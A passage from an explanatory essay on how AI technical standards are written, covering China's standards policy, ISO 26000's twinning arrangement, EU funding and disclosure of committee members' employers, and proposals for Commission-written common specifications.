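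The Chinese government is more supportive of the international bodies, and its approach is more centralised. A 2021 national plan set a target of adopting more than 85% of international standards as Chinese standards by 2025. In July 2025 China published an action plan for global AI governance that backed the work of ISO, IEC and ITU and called for standards on safety and ethics. China also proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation, headquartered in Shanghai.

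For China, then, leading projects and adopting the results are parts of one policy. Critics worry about the effect on countries that mainly adopt standards. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were proposing facial recognition standards at ITU, whose standards developing countries often adopt as policy. A government without its own experts could adopt surveillance requirements drafted by the companies that sell the cameras. The same could happen if an American vendor drafted a standard for hiring software.

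### Funded seats, shared leadership and disclosure

ISO 26000 was the most ambitious attempt to balance the membership of a standards committee. Brazil and Sweden led the work jointly, and the organisers paired rich and developing countries throughout the leadership, an arrangement ISO calls twinning. Each country could send experts from all six stakeholder groups. By the end, about 450 experts from 99 countries were taking part.

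Twinning succeeded in getting people to take part. Its effect on the content is harder to judge because ISO introduced it together with the stakeholder groups and the agreement with the ILO. The process took more than five years and produced guidance without requirements. A committee with a legal deadline, like JTC 21, would find that pace difficult, and vendors and unions might never have agreed to a binding text.

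The evidence on funding in Europe is similar. Participation has risen along with funding, but nobody has shown publicly how the money affected the texts of the standards. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, also distinguishes between being present and having an impact. BEUC considers the present system ill-equipped for the risks of AI, although it has produced more than 3,600 harmonised standards.

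Publishing participants' names and employers would be the easiest remedy. Corporate Europe Observatory suggested applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, and the Commission replied that the ban on conflicts of interest in those rules would exclude AI companies and their expertise. That is a good argument against the ban but not against publishing affiliations. IEEE requires participants to disclose their employers, and many companies still sit on its committees. The Commission also objected that publication might hurt CEN and CENELEC's business model. This concern has some force for drafts, which people might read instead of buying the finished standards, but very little for a list of names and employers.

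The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, would take some questions away from the committees. It suggests that the Commission write "common specifications" on safety and fundamental rights where harmonised standards fall short. It also proposes a public benchmarking institute to address questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers badly. Officials would then make choices that volunteers make now, and voters could at least hold the officials' political superiors responsible. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans for common specifications but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

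These European remedies would do little for applicants in Delhi or São Paulo. ISO's support for developing countries goes mainly to national standards bodies. An Indian trade union that wanted a say in SC 42 would therefore have to persuade the Bureau of Indian Standards to nominate the union's expert, then find funding for the expert's time.
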